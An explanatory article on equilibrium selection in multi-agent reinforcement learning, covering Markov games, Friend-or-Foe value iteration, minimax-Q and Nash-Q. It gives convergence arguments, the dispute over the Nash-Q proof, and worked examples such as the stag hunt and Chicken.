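# Friend-or-Foe value iteration, equilibrium selection and the predictability of learned agents

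## What is the problem of choosing among equilibria in multi-agent learning?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, trading programs or video game players, learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Each agent's reward depends on the others' actions as well as its own. Game theory calls the stable outcomes of such situations equilibria, and many learning algorithms aim to reach one. But a game often has several equilibria, and agents that aim at different ones can all do badly. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which equilibrium the agents reach and how they come to agree on it.

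### Markov games and value iteration

The usual model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. Michael Littman brought the model to machine learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), but only for two players with exactly opposed interests (a zero-sum game). The general-sum case, where interests may partly agree and partly conflict, turned out to be much harder. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman called it "really really really subtle" and thought it unclear whether it has a meaningful solution.

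A Markov game consists of a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step, the agents see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Their combined choices, called the joint action, and the current state determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. An agent with a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

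Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. Littman suggests thinking of γ as the probability that the game continues after each move.

With a single agent the model reduces to a Markov decision process, and a simple procedure called value iteration solves it. The procedure keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward the agent can expect from each state s onwards, and repeatedly replaces it as follows:

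V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and R is the immediate reward. The quantity to the right of "max over a" is the action's Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts well afterwards. Each sweep through the states shrinks the largest error in V by at least a factor of γ, so the estimates converge to the same answer from any starting point. If two actions tie for the highest Q-value, the maximum is unaffected and the agent can expect the same reward whichever it takes.

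With other agents present, a Q-value has to refer to a joint action. For two agents, Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) is the return agent 1 can expect in state s if it takes a₁ while agent 2 takes a₂, given some assumption about how both behave later. Agent 1 can no longer choose an action simply by taking the maximum Q-value, because it controls only a₁, and the best a₁ and its value usually depend on a₂. It may also be unable to obtain the maximum over both actions, since agent 2 chooses a₂.

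### Stage games and their equilibria

The standard approach is to treat the Q-values in a state as the payoffs of a game that the agents play once, called the stage game. These payoffs already include discounted future rewards, so an agent that plays the stage game well also takes the future into account. Value iteration can then replace the maximum with the value of a solution to the stage game, but we still have to choose which solution to use.

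Shapley's choice works for two players with opposed interests. Each player maximises its reward against the worst the other can do. Such a stage game may have several solutions, but they all have the same value, so the update stays well defined and converges much as it does for one agent. General-sum games need a broader solution concept, most commonly the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise.

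The simplest example of a game with more than one equilibrium is two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. Each can keep to their own left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each receives 1; otherwise they collide and each receives 0. The 2026 paper *Convention for One Thought* describes this matching game as the central example in the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969).

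| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver 1 keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who switched alone would crash. Both keeping right is another, for the same reason. In a third, each driver tosses a coin to choose a side. Each side is then equally good against the other driver's coin toss, so neither driver can improve on the average payoff of ½.

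Suppose both drivers work out the game correctly, but driver 1 plays its part in the left-hand equilibrium and driver 2 plays its part in the right-hand one. They crash, even though neither is wrong about the payoffs and each action belongs to an equilibrium worth 1 to both. This can happen because an equilibrium is a pair of actions, and each driver chooses only its own action.

Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem. If the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also notes that an equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a minimum payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium, so designers can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Equilibrium strategies do not provide this guarantee to agents with common interests.

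The same work includes a small experiment on this, in which researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on the driving conventions of different countries. One learned to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The failures are unsurprising, since the researchers trained the models to follow conflicting conventions. It is perhaps more informative that the models without this training usually coordinated even though nobody had assigned them a convention, presumably because they shared the same defaults.

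Human drivers rely on more than the payoffs too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis counts a regularity as a convention only if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, some other regularity would have served instead, and all this is common knowledge. The economist H. Peyton Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes a convention more briefly as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". The equilibrium explains why the behaviour is self-enforcing, but the expectation has to come from somewhere else, such as a law, a history of past encounters or a shared way of reasoning.

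### When the equilibria are not equally good

In the driving game, each driver gets the same value from either of the two equilibria without coin-tossing, so a learning algorithm that considers only those two can compute the value of the state without choosing between them. It must still choose between them to pick an action. Often the value also depends on which equilibrium is chosen. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the example of Chicken, in which two vehicles on a collision course can each stay or swerve. If both stay, each gets 0. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. The game has three Nash equilibria, worth (7, 2), (2, 7) and roughly (4.67, 4.67) to the two agents.

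If Chicken is the stage game in some state, the value of that state to the first agent is therefore 7, 2 or 4.67, depending on the equilibrium. Value iteration propagates this value to the Q-values of every state from which the agents can reach this one, which may change the equilibria there. Equilibrium selection thus affects both the values the algorithm computes and the actions the agent takes. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists multiple equilibria among the obstacles that the field's early algorithms did not overcome.

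A shared signal, such as a traffic light, can help. The light shows one driver green and the other red, and each does best to obey as long as the other does. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint actions such that, when a signal draws one joint action and gives each agent its part as an instruction, no agent gains by disobeying if the others obey. In Chicken, a light that gives each driver priority half the time yields an average of 4.5 each and no collisions. Drivers can do better with a device that chooses with equal probability among "both swerve", "only the first swerves" and "only the second swerves", and tells each driver only its own part. A driver told to stay knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to stay or swerve, and averages 4 by obeying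 and 3.5 by disobeying. Both therefore obey and average 5 each, which is more than they get in the randomised Nash equilibrium.

Agents that use correlated equilibrium still have to choose among equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so there are at least as many to choose from. The agents also need a signal that they all observe and interpret in the same way.

Game theorists have also proposed criteria for ranking equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does, and at least one player more. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to do either. The two criteria can conflict. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare, while a hunter who goes for hare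 alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Stag is payoff-dominant, but hare is risk-dominant because it averages 2.5 against a partner who picks at random, while stag averages 2. Albrecht and colleagues explain how learning can favour the worse outcome. Early on, agents explore more or less at random, and each finds that stag often yields nothing. Both then shift towards hare, which lowers stag's average payoff further. Neither criterion helps on the narrow road, because left and right are mirror images.

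### Determinism, predictability, coordination and exploitation

A fixed rule for choosing among equilibria may make an agent do the same thing every time, but that doesn't necessarily solve the selection problem, which involves several distinct properties.

Whether a policy is deterministic depends only on the agent. A car whose software always keeps left has a deterministic policy, even if no other driver has ever seen the car. An agent is predictable if its counterpart can forecast its action from what the counterpart knows, so predictability depends on the counterpart too. A driver meeting the car for the first time may have no basis for a forecast. Conversely, a driver who obeys a light that changes at random does not always do the same thing, but anyone who can see the light knows what the driver will do. Even full knowledge of a policy does not always make an agent predictable. If a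 rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move with probability one third, opponents who know this will still guess the next move only a third of the time.

Successful coordination depends on the agents' combined actions, and being able to predict each other is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Two drivers who each choose a side of the road by tossing a coin pass safely half the time, although neither can predict the other's choice. Two Chicken players who are both known to stay on course can predict each other perfectly, but they still collide if neither responds by swerving.

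Resistance to exploitation concerns the payoff an agent keeps when its counterpart picks the reply that hurts it most. The highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself is its security value. On the narrow road, a driver who always keeps left guarantees nothing, because a malicious driver could keep right and cause a crash. Tossing a coin to choose a side guarantees ½ on average against anyone, which is the security value of the game. But the coin toss also averages only ½ with a friendly driver, who could have secured 1 for both by knowing which side to take.

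Littman's 1994 experiments show how badly a deterministic policy can do against an opponent that learns to exploit it. For a two-player version of soccer on a four-by-five grid, Littman trained some policies with ordinary Q-learning, which produces deterministic policies, and others with minimax-Q, which assumes a worst-case opponent and can randomise. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger against it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%, where perfect play would have broken even. Littman attributed the shortfall to incomplete training. The challengers had no access to the policies' code or Q-values and learned only from play, so an opponent can learn to exploit an agent from its behaviour even when the agent's selection rule stays private.

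Friend-or-Foe value iteration makes up for the missing maximum by assuming that each of the other agents either helps the learner as much as possible or hurts it as much as possible. Nash-Q, a slightly older method, instead computes a Nash equilibrium of each stage game. With either method, a state may still have several equilibria of equal value, and the agent has to choose an action. If it breaks the tie by a fixed rule that makes its policy deterministic, whether a counterpart can predict its action depends on what the counterpart knows. A correct prediction leads to coordination only if the counterpart is able and willing to play its part of the same equilibrium. Otherwise, it may leave the agent open to exploitation.

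## How does Friend-or-Foe value iteration work?

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, proposed replacing the single-agent maximum with two updates, one for friends, who choose whatever is best for the learner, and one for foes, who choose whatever is worst for it. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, find it more informative to think of these as two algorithms for two special classes of games than as one. Friend-VI and Foe-VI work from a known model of the game, while Friend-Q and Foe-Q learn from experience.

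### The two updates

Both versions begin each sweep in the same way. Agent 1 has an estimate V₁ of how much it can expect from each state, and uses it to compute a Q-value for every joint action:

Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) = R₁(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) V₁(s′)

The two methods differ in how they turn these Q-values into a new value for the state:

Friend-VI: V₁(s) ← max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

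Foe-VI: V₁(s) ← max over π of [min over a₂ of Σ π(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)]

The Friend update treats the game as if one controller chose both actions. The agent finds the joint action with the highest Q-value, plays its own part, and assumes agent 2 will play the other part.

In the Foe update, π is a mixed strategy that gives each of agent 1's actions a probability π(a₁), and the sum runs over those actions. The opponent may know these probabilities, but it chooses its own action without seeing which one agent 1 draws. The minimum needs to cover only single actions a₂, because an opponent that randomises holds agent 1 to an average of the values those actions would give, and an average is never below the lowest of them.

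There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so the agent can't try them all. Littman's 1994 paper finds the best one with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the probabilities π(a₁) and a number v, the payoff that the agent can guarantee. The program makes v as large as possible, subject to

Σ π(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ≥ v for every opponent action a₂,

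with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1. The largest feasible v becomes the new V₁(s), and the accompanying π is the agent's strategy in that state. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, randomising brings no advantage and the agent can simply compute the maximum over a₁ of the minimum over a₂.

### Groups of friends and foes

With more than two agents, some may be friends and others foes. Let x₁, …, xₖ be the actions of the learner and its friends, and y₁, …, yₗ the actions of the foes. In the general update, which Lu and Yan (2020), in *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out, the learner's side picks its strategies to maximise the learner's expected Q-value, and the foes then jointly pick the actions that minimise it:

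Vᵢ(s) ← max over π₁, …, πₖ of [min over y₁, …, yₗ of Σ π₁(x₁)···πₖ(xₖ) Qᵢ(s, x₁, …, xₖ, y₁, …, yₗ)]

This update reduces to the Friend update when the learner has no foes, since randomising can't raise a maximum, and to the Foe update when it has no friends.

In this formula each friend randomises separately, which can lower the payoff they can guarantee. Suppose that two friends each choose A or B while a foe tries to guess their choice. The friends get 1 if they choose the same letter and the foe names the other one, and 0 otherwise. If they toss separate coins, they agree on the letter the foe didn't name only a quarter of the time, and no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more. With one shared coin they would always agree and get ½ on average. A shared coin also keeps the problem a linear program, whereas with separate coins the unknown probabilities multiply each other.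 But a shared coin requires a signal that the friends can see and the foe can't.

### What the agent has to know

The designer tells the agent who is a friend and who is a foe, and neither update includes a step for working this out. The agent treats the label as fact, even if it is wrong. The labels are also stronger than the everyday words. A "friend" here maximises the learner's reward regardless of its own, and a "foe" minimises the learner's reward even when this lowers its own.

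Because both assumptions concern only the learner's reward, agent 1 doesn't need to know agent 2's rewards or estimate its Q-values. But agent 1 must observe agent 2's actions, since its table has an entry for each joint action. Littman's soccer game has two players with five actions each, so the table needs 25 entries per state. With five such players, it would need 3,125.

### Why the values converge

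We can prove convergence by showing that the update brings any two different estimates closer together. Let V and W be two estimates of agent 1's state values, and let ε be the largest difference between them in any state.

For a given joint action, the Q-values computed from V and W include the same immediate reward, so they differ only by γ times the average difference between V and W in the next states. That average cannot exceed ε, so the Q-values differ by at most γε.

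Friend-VI then takes the maximum Q-value over joint actions. The joint action with the highest Q-value under V has a Q-value under W that is lower by at most γε, so the maximum under W can't be more than γε below the maximum under V. The same argument with V and W exchanged gives the reverse bound, so the two maxima differ by at most γε, even if different joint actions attain them.

The proof for Foe-VI needs one more step. For any mixed strategy π and opponent action, the agent's expected payoffs under the two sets of Q-values differ by at most γε, because each is an average under π of numbers that differ by at most that much. The opponent action that hurts the agent most under W leaves it at most γε better off under V, so the worst case under V is at most γε above the worst case under W. Exchanging V and W again gives the reverse bound, so the worst cases differ by at most γε for every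 π. The argument about maxima, applied to strategies instead of joint actions, then shows that the best worst cases also differ by at most γε.

One sweep therefore reduces the largest difference from ε to at most γε. Successive estimates get closer at the same rate, so they converge to a limit that another sweep leaves unchanged. There can be only one such limit, because a sweep would bring any two closer together, which contradicts leaving both unchanged. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce it by a factor of at least 100.

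Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, call an operation a non-expansion if it never enlarges the largest difference. Their examples include the maximum, minimum, mean and median. The mode (the most common value) is not a non-expansion, because a tiny change in the numbers can make it jump. The value of a Nash equilibrium can jump similarly, which Lu and Yan give as a reason why learning based on Nash equilibria may fail to converge in general-sum games.

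### Learning from experience

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and the reward function. An agent that lacks them can use Q-learning, which changes one entry of the table after each step:

Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + α [r₁ + γV₁(s′)]

r₁ is the reward that agent 1 has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the learning rate α sets the weight given to the new observation. Friend-Q computes V₁(s′) with the Friend formula, and Foe-Q computes it with the Foe formula. Friend-Q is thus ordinary Q-learning in which each joint action counts as a single action. For two players, Foe-Q is the minimax-Q algorithm that Littman introduced in 1994.

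In the 1994 soccer experiments, a minimax-Q agent chose a random action with probability 0.2 on each turn to explore, and otherwise drew its action from its current policy. It then updated the Q-value for the joint action played and solved the linear program for that state again to get a new policy and value. Solving a linear program at every step takes a lot of computation, a drawback Littman acknowledged.

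The proof for value iteration doesn't carry over directly to Q-learning, because Q-learning updates entries one at a time and uses random samples instead of exact averages. In the 2019 retrospective, Littman recalls being unable to prove that minimax-Q converges until Csaba Szepesvári helped work out suitable conditions. Littman later learned that the corresponding result for value iteration dated from 1953, before anyone had defined Markov decision processes.

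Littman and Szepesvári's theorem reduces the harder problem to the easier one. Apart from sampling noise, an update leaves an entry with 1 − α of its old error and adds at most αγ times the largest error in the table. These weights sum to less than 1, so errors tend to shrink, and the noise averages out if α falls at a suitable rate. For each state and joint action, the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as they do when the rate is 1/n at the nth visit. If the rewards also have finite variance, the Q-values converge with probability 1 to the ones that value iteration would find. Szepesvári and Littman (1999) later gave a general treatment that again covers Markov games, in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

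Littman's soccer agents used a different schedule, which multiplied α by 0.9999954 after every step. Even if training had continued forever, these rates would have added up to only about 217,000, so the theorem doesn't cover them. This matters little in a run of a million steps, but the guarantee depends on details that programmers often ignore in practice.

A more serious difficulty is that every joint action has to keep recurring in every state, but the learner chooses only its own actions. If agent 2 never plays some action, agent 1 never learns what that action leads to. Littman acknowledges in the retrospective that an uncooperative opponent could keep minimax-Q in a small part of the game during training, and that it might then play extremely badly elsewhere. Littman prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a later algorithm that learns a model of the game and assumes the highest possible reward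 in states it hasn't visited often enough. This assumption makes the agent explore unfamiliar states, and R-Max plays near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps.

### When the values belong to a Nash equilibrium

Convergence means that the computation settles on definite values, but the agents' actual returns may differ from them. The Friend value is the most agent 1 could get if every agent acted to maximize agent 1's return, so no policy can achieve a higher return. The Foe value is agent 1's security value, which its Foe policy guarantees. Agent 1's return in a Nash equilibrium lies between these two values and may equal neither.

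Littman identified two kinds of equilibrium for which the values are correct. Uᵢ(π) denotes agent i's expected discounted reward when the agents follow the policies π = (π₁, …, πₙ), and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of every agent except i. In a Markov game, the conditions below must hold from every starting state.

A coordination equilibrium gives every agent the highest reward it could get under any combination of policies:

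Uᵢ(π) = max over π′ of Uᵢ(π′), for every agent i.

Such a π is automatically a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can improve on their maximum.

An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent is worse off if the others change their policies in any way:

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ), for every agent i and every π′₋ᵢ.

If a game has a coordination equilibrium, the Friend values are the values of that equilibrium, because both are the highest values the agents can get. If it has an adversarial equilibrium π, the Foe values (the agents' security values) are the values of π. Agent i's policy in π guarantees it Uᵢ(π), because the others can't lower its value by changing their policies. It can't guarantee itself more, because the others could keep to π₋ᵢ, and Uᵢ(π) is the best it can do against those policies. If a game has several coordination equilibria, they therefore all have the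 same values, and the same is true of adversarial equilibria.

Two types of game always meet one of the conditions. If all agents receive the same reward, the policies that maximise it form a coordination equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium is adversarial, because a deviation that hurt one player would benefit the player who deviated, which a Nash equilibrium rules out. Other games can qualify, but Shoham and colleagues consider natural examples hard to find. These two types remain the standard test cases for convergence. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) establishes convergence to equilibrium in both, for agents that learn only from the payoffs they receive.

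Chicken, played once with the payoffs given earlier, has neither kind of equilibrium. Two Friend agents each compute a value of 7, expecting the other to swerve, so both stay and get 0 each. Two Foe agents each compute a value of 2, so both swerve and get 6 each. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could have got 7 by staying while the other swerved. Other ways of computing the stage-game value don't solve the problem in general. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman constructed games in which the existing variants of value iteration can't find a stationary equilibrium, one whose policies don't change over time.

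Agents with correct values can still fail to coordinate their actions, even when a coordination equilibrium exists. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that Friend-Q is guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium of a one-shot game only if there is a single best equilibrium, since several joint actions can tie for best.

### A stag hunt, worked through

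A small stag hunt shows how much the label matters. In every round, two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. If both choose Stag, each receives 4. A hunter who chooses Stag alone receives 0, and a hunter who chooses Hare receives 3 whatever the other does. This makes the game slightly simpler than the Stag Hunt described earlier. There is one state, and the discount factor is 0.5.

A Friend agent looks for the best joint action, which is always for both players to choose Stag. Starting from 0, its value becomes 4 after one sweep, 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 after two, and 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 after three.

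A Foe agent that plays Stag with probability p has an expected payoff of 3 + p if the other agent chooses Stag and 3(1 − p) if the other chooses Hare. Hare is the worst case, and the agent's best response to it is p = 0, which guarantees 3 per round. Its value is therefore 3 after the first iteration, 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 after the second, and so on.

| Sweeps | Friend-VI | Foe-VI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
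| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.625 |
| Limit | 8 | 6 |

The error halves with each sweep in both columns, as the proof requires for γ = 0.5. In the limit, the Friend agent's Q-values are 8 if both play Stag, 4 if it plays Stag alone, and 7 if it plays Hare, so it plays Stag. The Foe agent's Q-values are all lower by 1 because it expects less from later rounds. Its highest is still 7, for both playing Stag, but it doesn't rely on the other hunter to play Stag, so it plays Hare, which is worth 6 whatever the other hunter does.

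Two Friend agents both hunt stag and earn 8 each, which matches their computed values. Two Foe agents both hunt hare and earn 6 each, which also matches. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Stag for both is a coordination equilibrium because 4 is the highest payoff in the game, and Hare for both is an adversarial equilibrium because a hunter who chooses Hare gets the same payoff whatever the other does. Each method has found correct equilibrium values, but for different equilibria. In this game, the designer selects the equilibrium by choosing the Friend or Foe label.

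If a Friend agent plays against a Foe agent, the Friend agent chooses Stag and the Foe agent chooses Hare. The Friend agent gets 0 in every round, although its computed value is 8. The Foe agent gets 6, which matches its computed value.

More experience wouldn't help the Friend agent, even if it kept learning with Friend-Q. Each failed hunt updates the entry for playing Stag alone, which settles at 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. This value is correct if both hunters play Stag from the next round on, as the agent assumes. The entry for both playing Stag stays at 8, so the agent keeps choosing Stag. Nothing in the update checks the agent's assumption against how often the other hunter actually helps.

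### When Foe-VI calls for a coin flip

In the stag hunt, both methods lead to a deterministic policy. A Friend agent can always use a deterministic policy, because at least one joint action attains the maximum. A Foe agent sometimes has to randomise, and the simplest example is matching pennies. Two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and agent 2 gets the opposite payoffs.

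Let p be the probability that agent 1 shows heads. The linear program has one constraint for each of agent 2's actions:

p − (1 − p) ≥ v if agent 2 shows heads,

(1 − p) − p ≥ v if agent 2 shows tails.

Adding the two gives 0 ≥ 2v, so agent 1 can't guarantee more than 0. It can guarantee 0 only with p = ½, a fair coin flip. If the players repeat the game with a discount factor of 0.5, the value stays at 0 and the agent flips the coin every round. An agent that always showed heads could guarantee only −1 per round, or −2 in total. Friend-VI would give the repeated game a value of 2, on the assumption that agent 2 always matches.

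Foe-VI is still deterministic as a computation here, since it returns p = ½ every time. Only the action varies.

Larger games can also require random choices. Littman describes a position in the soccer game in which a defender can block the attacker indefinitely if the attacker always makes the same choice. The attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving down the grid.

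## How does Nash-Q choose an equilibrium, and when does it converge?

Unlike Friend-or-Foe value iteration, Nash-Q doesn't need a designer to label the other agents in advance. Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent learn the other agents' Q-values as well as its own, and use them to work out what everyone will do. The method therefore applies to games in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. But a Nash-Q agent has to choose among equilibria throughout learning, because the equilibrium it picks in one state affects the values it learns for other states.

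### One step of Nash-Q

With two agents, agent 1 keeps two tables. Q₁ contains its estimates of its own return for each state and joint action, and Q₂ contains its estimates of agent 2's return. Agent 2 keeps its own versions of both tables. Suppose the agents play (a₁, a₂) in state s, receive rewards r₁ and r₂, and arrive in state s′. Agent 1 then does the following:

1. It treats its Q-values in s′ as the payoffs of a stage game, with Q₁ for itself and Q₂ for agent 2.
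2. It computes a Nash equilibrium (π₁, π₂) of this game.
3. It computes each agent's expected payoff in that equilibrium, Nashᵢ(s′) = Σ π₁(b₁) π₂(b₂) Qᵢ(s′, b₁, b₂), where the sum runs over all joint actions (b₁, b₂).
4. It updates both tables, for i = 1 and i = 2:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) + α [rᵢ + γ Nashᵢ(s′)]

Agent 2 does the same with its own tables. The aim is to reach Q-values that a further update would leave unchanged on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes this condition as

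Qᵢ*(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Nashᵢ(Q*(s′)),

where a is a joint action and P gives the probability of each next state. With a single agent, the equilibrium is simply the best action, and Nash-Q becomes ordinary Q-learning.

Nash-Q requires more of an agent than Friend-Q or Foe-Q. Each agent must observe the others' rewards and keep one table for every agent, including itself. In a game with five soccer players and five actions each, an agent would store 15,625 entries per state, five times as many as with Friend-Q. Computing a Nash equilibrium is harder in general than solving the linear program in Foe-Q, and Nash-Q has to do it after every step.

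### What happens if the agents pick different equilibria

Step 2 does not specify which equilibrium to compute. Suppose that agent 1 first decides alone whether to stop, which gives both agents 4 and ends the game, or to go on to one round of Chicken. Chicken has an equilibrium worth 7 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and another with these payoffs reversed. The discount factor is 0.9, and each agent uses the equilibrium that is better for itself. Once they have learned the rewards, their tables give these values for agent 1 and agent 2:

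| | In agent 1's tables | In agent 2's tables |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Chicken | 7, 2 | 2, 7 |
| Going on to Chicken, discounted | 6.3, 1.8 | 1.8, 6.3 |
| The first state | 6.3, 1.8 | 4, 4 |

Agent 1 goes on to Chicken because it expects 6.3 from going on and 4 from stopping. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to stop, because agent 2's tables give agent 1 only 1.8 for going on. The agents therefore also disagree about the value of the first state, and they would disagree about the value of any state before it. When they reach Chicken, both stay on course and get 0.

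More experience doesn't correct this. Both agents have learned that they get 0 if neither swerves, but each agent updates its table using the payoff of the equilibrium it has computed, regardless of how often the other agent plays the action that equilibrium assigns it. If both agents instead used the equilibrium that favours agent 1, their tables would match and agent 2 would swerve.

Shoham and colleagues point out that Nash-Q must be considered nondeterministic if it is supposed to cover all general-sum games, because the Nash payoff may not be unique. A selection rule removes this ambiguity, but the basic method doesn't include one. Hu and Wellman had already recommended in 1998 combining the algorithm with other learning techniques when a game has several equilibria.

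### The dispute over the proof

The 1998 paper included a proof that Nash-Q converges to a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. The proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together, as the Friend and Foe updates do. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) gave a counterexample to the lemma and identified the flaw in its proof.

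A variation on the stag hunt illustrates how an update based on Nash equilibria can push values apart. Two hunters get 4 each if both choose Stag and 3 each if both choose Hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose Stag gets 0 and the other gets t. Compare the Q-values when t is 3.99 with those when t is 4.01:

- With t = 3.99, both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and it gives each hunter the highest payoff in the game. A hunter who uses this equilibrium computes a value of 4.
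- With t = 4.01, Hare is better whatever the other hunter does. The only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, and its value is 3.

The two sets of Q-values differ by at most 0.02, but the resulting values differ by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next update can turn this into a difference of 0.9 in the Q-values of an earlier state. This happens because the hunters switch between two kinds of equilibrium. Both hunters choosing Hare is an equilibrium in both versions, and neither hunter would lose if the other deviated. If they used this equilibrium every time, they would compute a value of 3 in both versions.

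Bowling also introduced stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds, and examined how they narrow the class of games the theorem covers. Littman's 2001 paper then reinterpreted Nash-Q as two methods, Friend-Q and Foe-Q, each for its own class of games. Shoham and colleagues consider this the most explicit statement of what Nash-Q achieves. They credit Bowling, Littman, and Hu and Wellman's journal version with resolving the dispute.

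### The final condition

That journal version is Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Its theorem makes the same kind of assumptions about exploration and learning rates as Littman and Szepesvári's. It also requires one of two further conditions, which *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) restates as follows:

- Every stage game, in every state and at every time during learning, has a global optimum (a coordination equilibrium, which gives each agent its highest payoff), and the agents update with its payoffs.
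- Every stage game, in every state and at every time during learning, has a saddle point (an adversarial equilibrium, in which no agent becomes worse off if the others deviate), and the agents update with its payoffs.

The theorem doesn't cover a run in which some stage games have only a global optimum and others have only a saddle point. If a stage game has both, the theorem requires the agents to use the same kind of equilibrium there as in all the other stage games.

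Under either condition, an agent's choice among equilibria of the required kind does not affect the values, because all global optima of a stage game have the same payoffs, and so do all saddle points. The Nash-Q update therefore gives the same values as the Friend update in the first case and the Foe update in the second. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021), which studies agents that learn with outside advice, concludes that Nash-Q does not need to compute an equilibrium under such conditions. The choice of equilibrium still affects the agents' actions, as in the driving game.

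The condition is hard to check beforehand because it concerns the Q-values during learning, which depend on the starting values, the learning rates and the order in which the agents try joint actions, as well as the game's rewards. It is easy to check in two cases. If all agents receive the same rewards and their tables start out equal, every update keeps the tables equal, so each stage game has a global optimum. If two agents receive opposite rewards and their tables start out as exact opposites, each stage game is zero-sum and has a saddle point. With either reward structure, unrelated random starting values could violate the condition at the start. Shoham and colleagues think the condition is extremely unlikely to hold throughout learning in general-sum games.

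### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman's sufficient condition for convergence may be stricter than necessary, and they tested Nash-Q on two games that violate it. In both games, two agents start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and move one cell at a time. If they try to enter the same cell, they collide and stay where they were.

In the first game, each agent heads for the top corner diagonally opposite its start. The shortest routes take four moves, and several pairs of them avoid a collision. The game therefore has many equilibria, all with the same values.

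In the second game, both agents head for the middle cell of the top row, and both receive the reward if they arrive together. Each can get there in three moves by first stepping sideways into the bottom middle cell, but they can't both enter it. Otherwise, an agent must go straight up through a barrier, a move that succeeds only half the time. If one agent steps sideways and the other fails at the barrier, the one that stepped sideways reaches the goal alone and the game ends.

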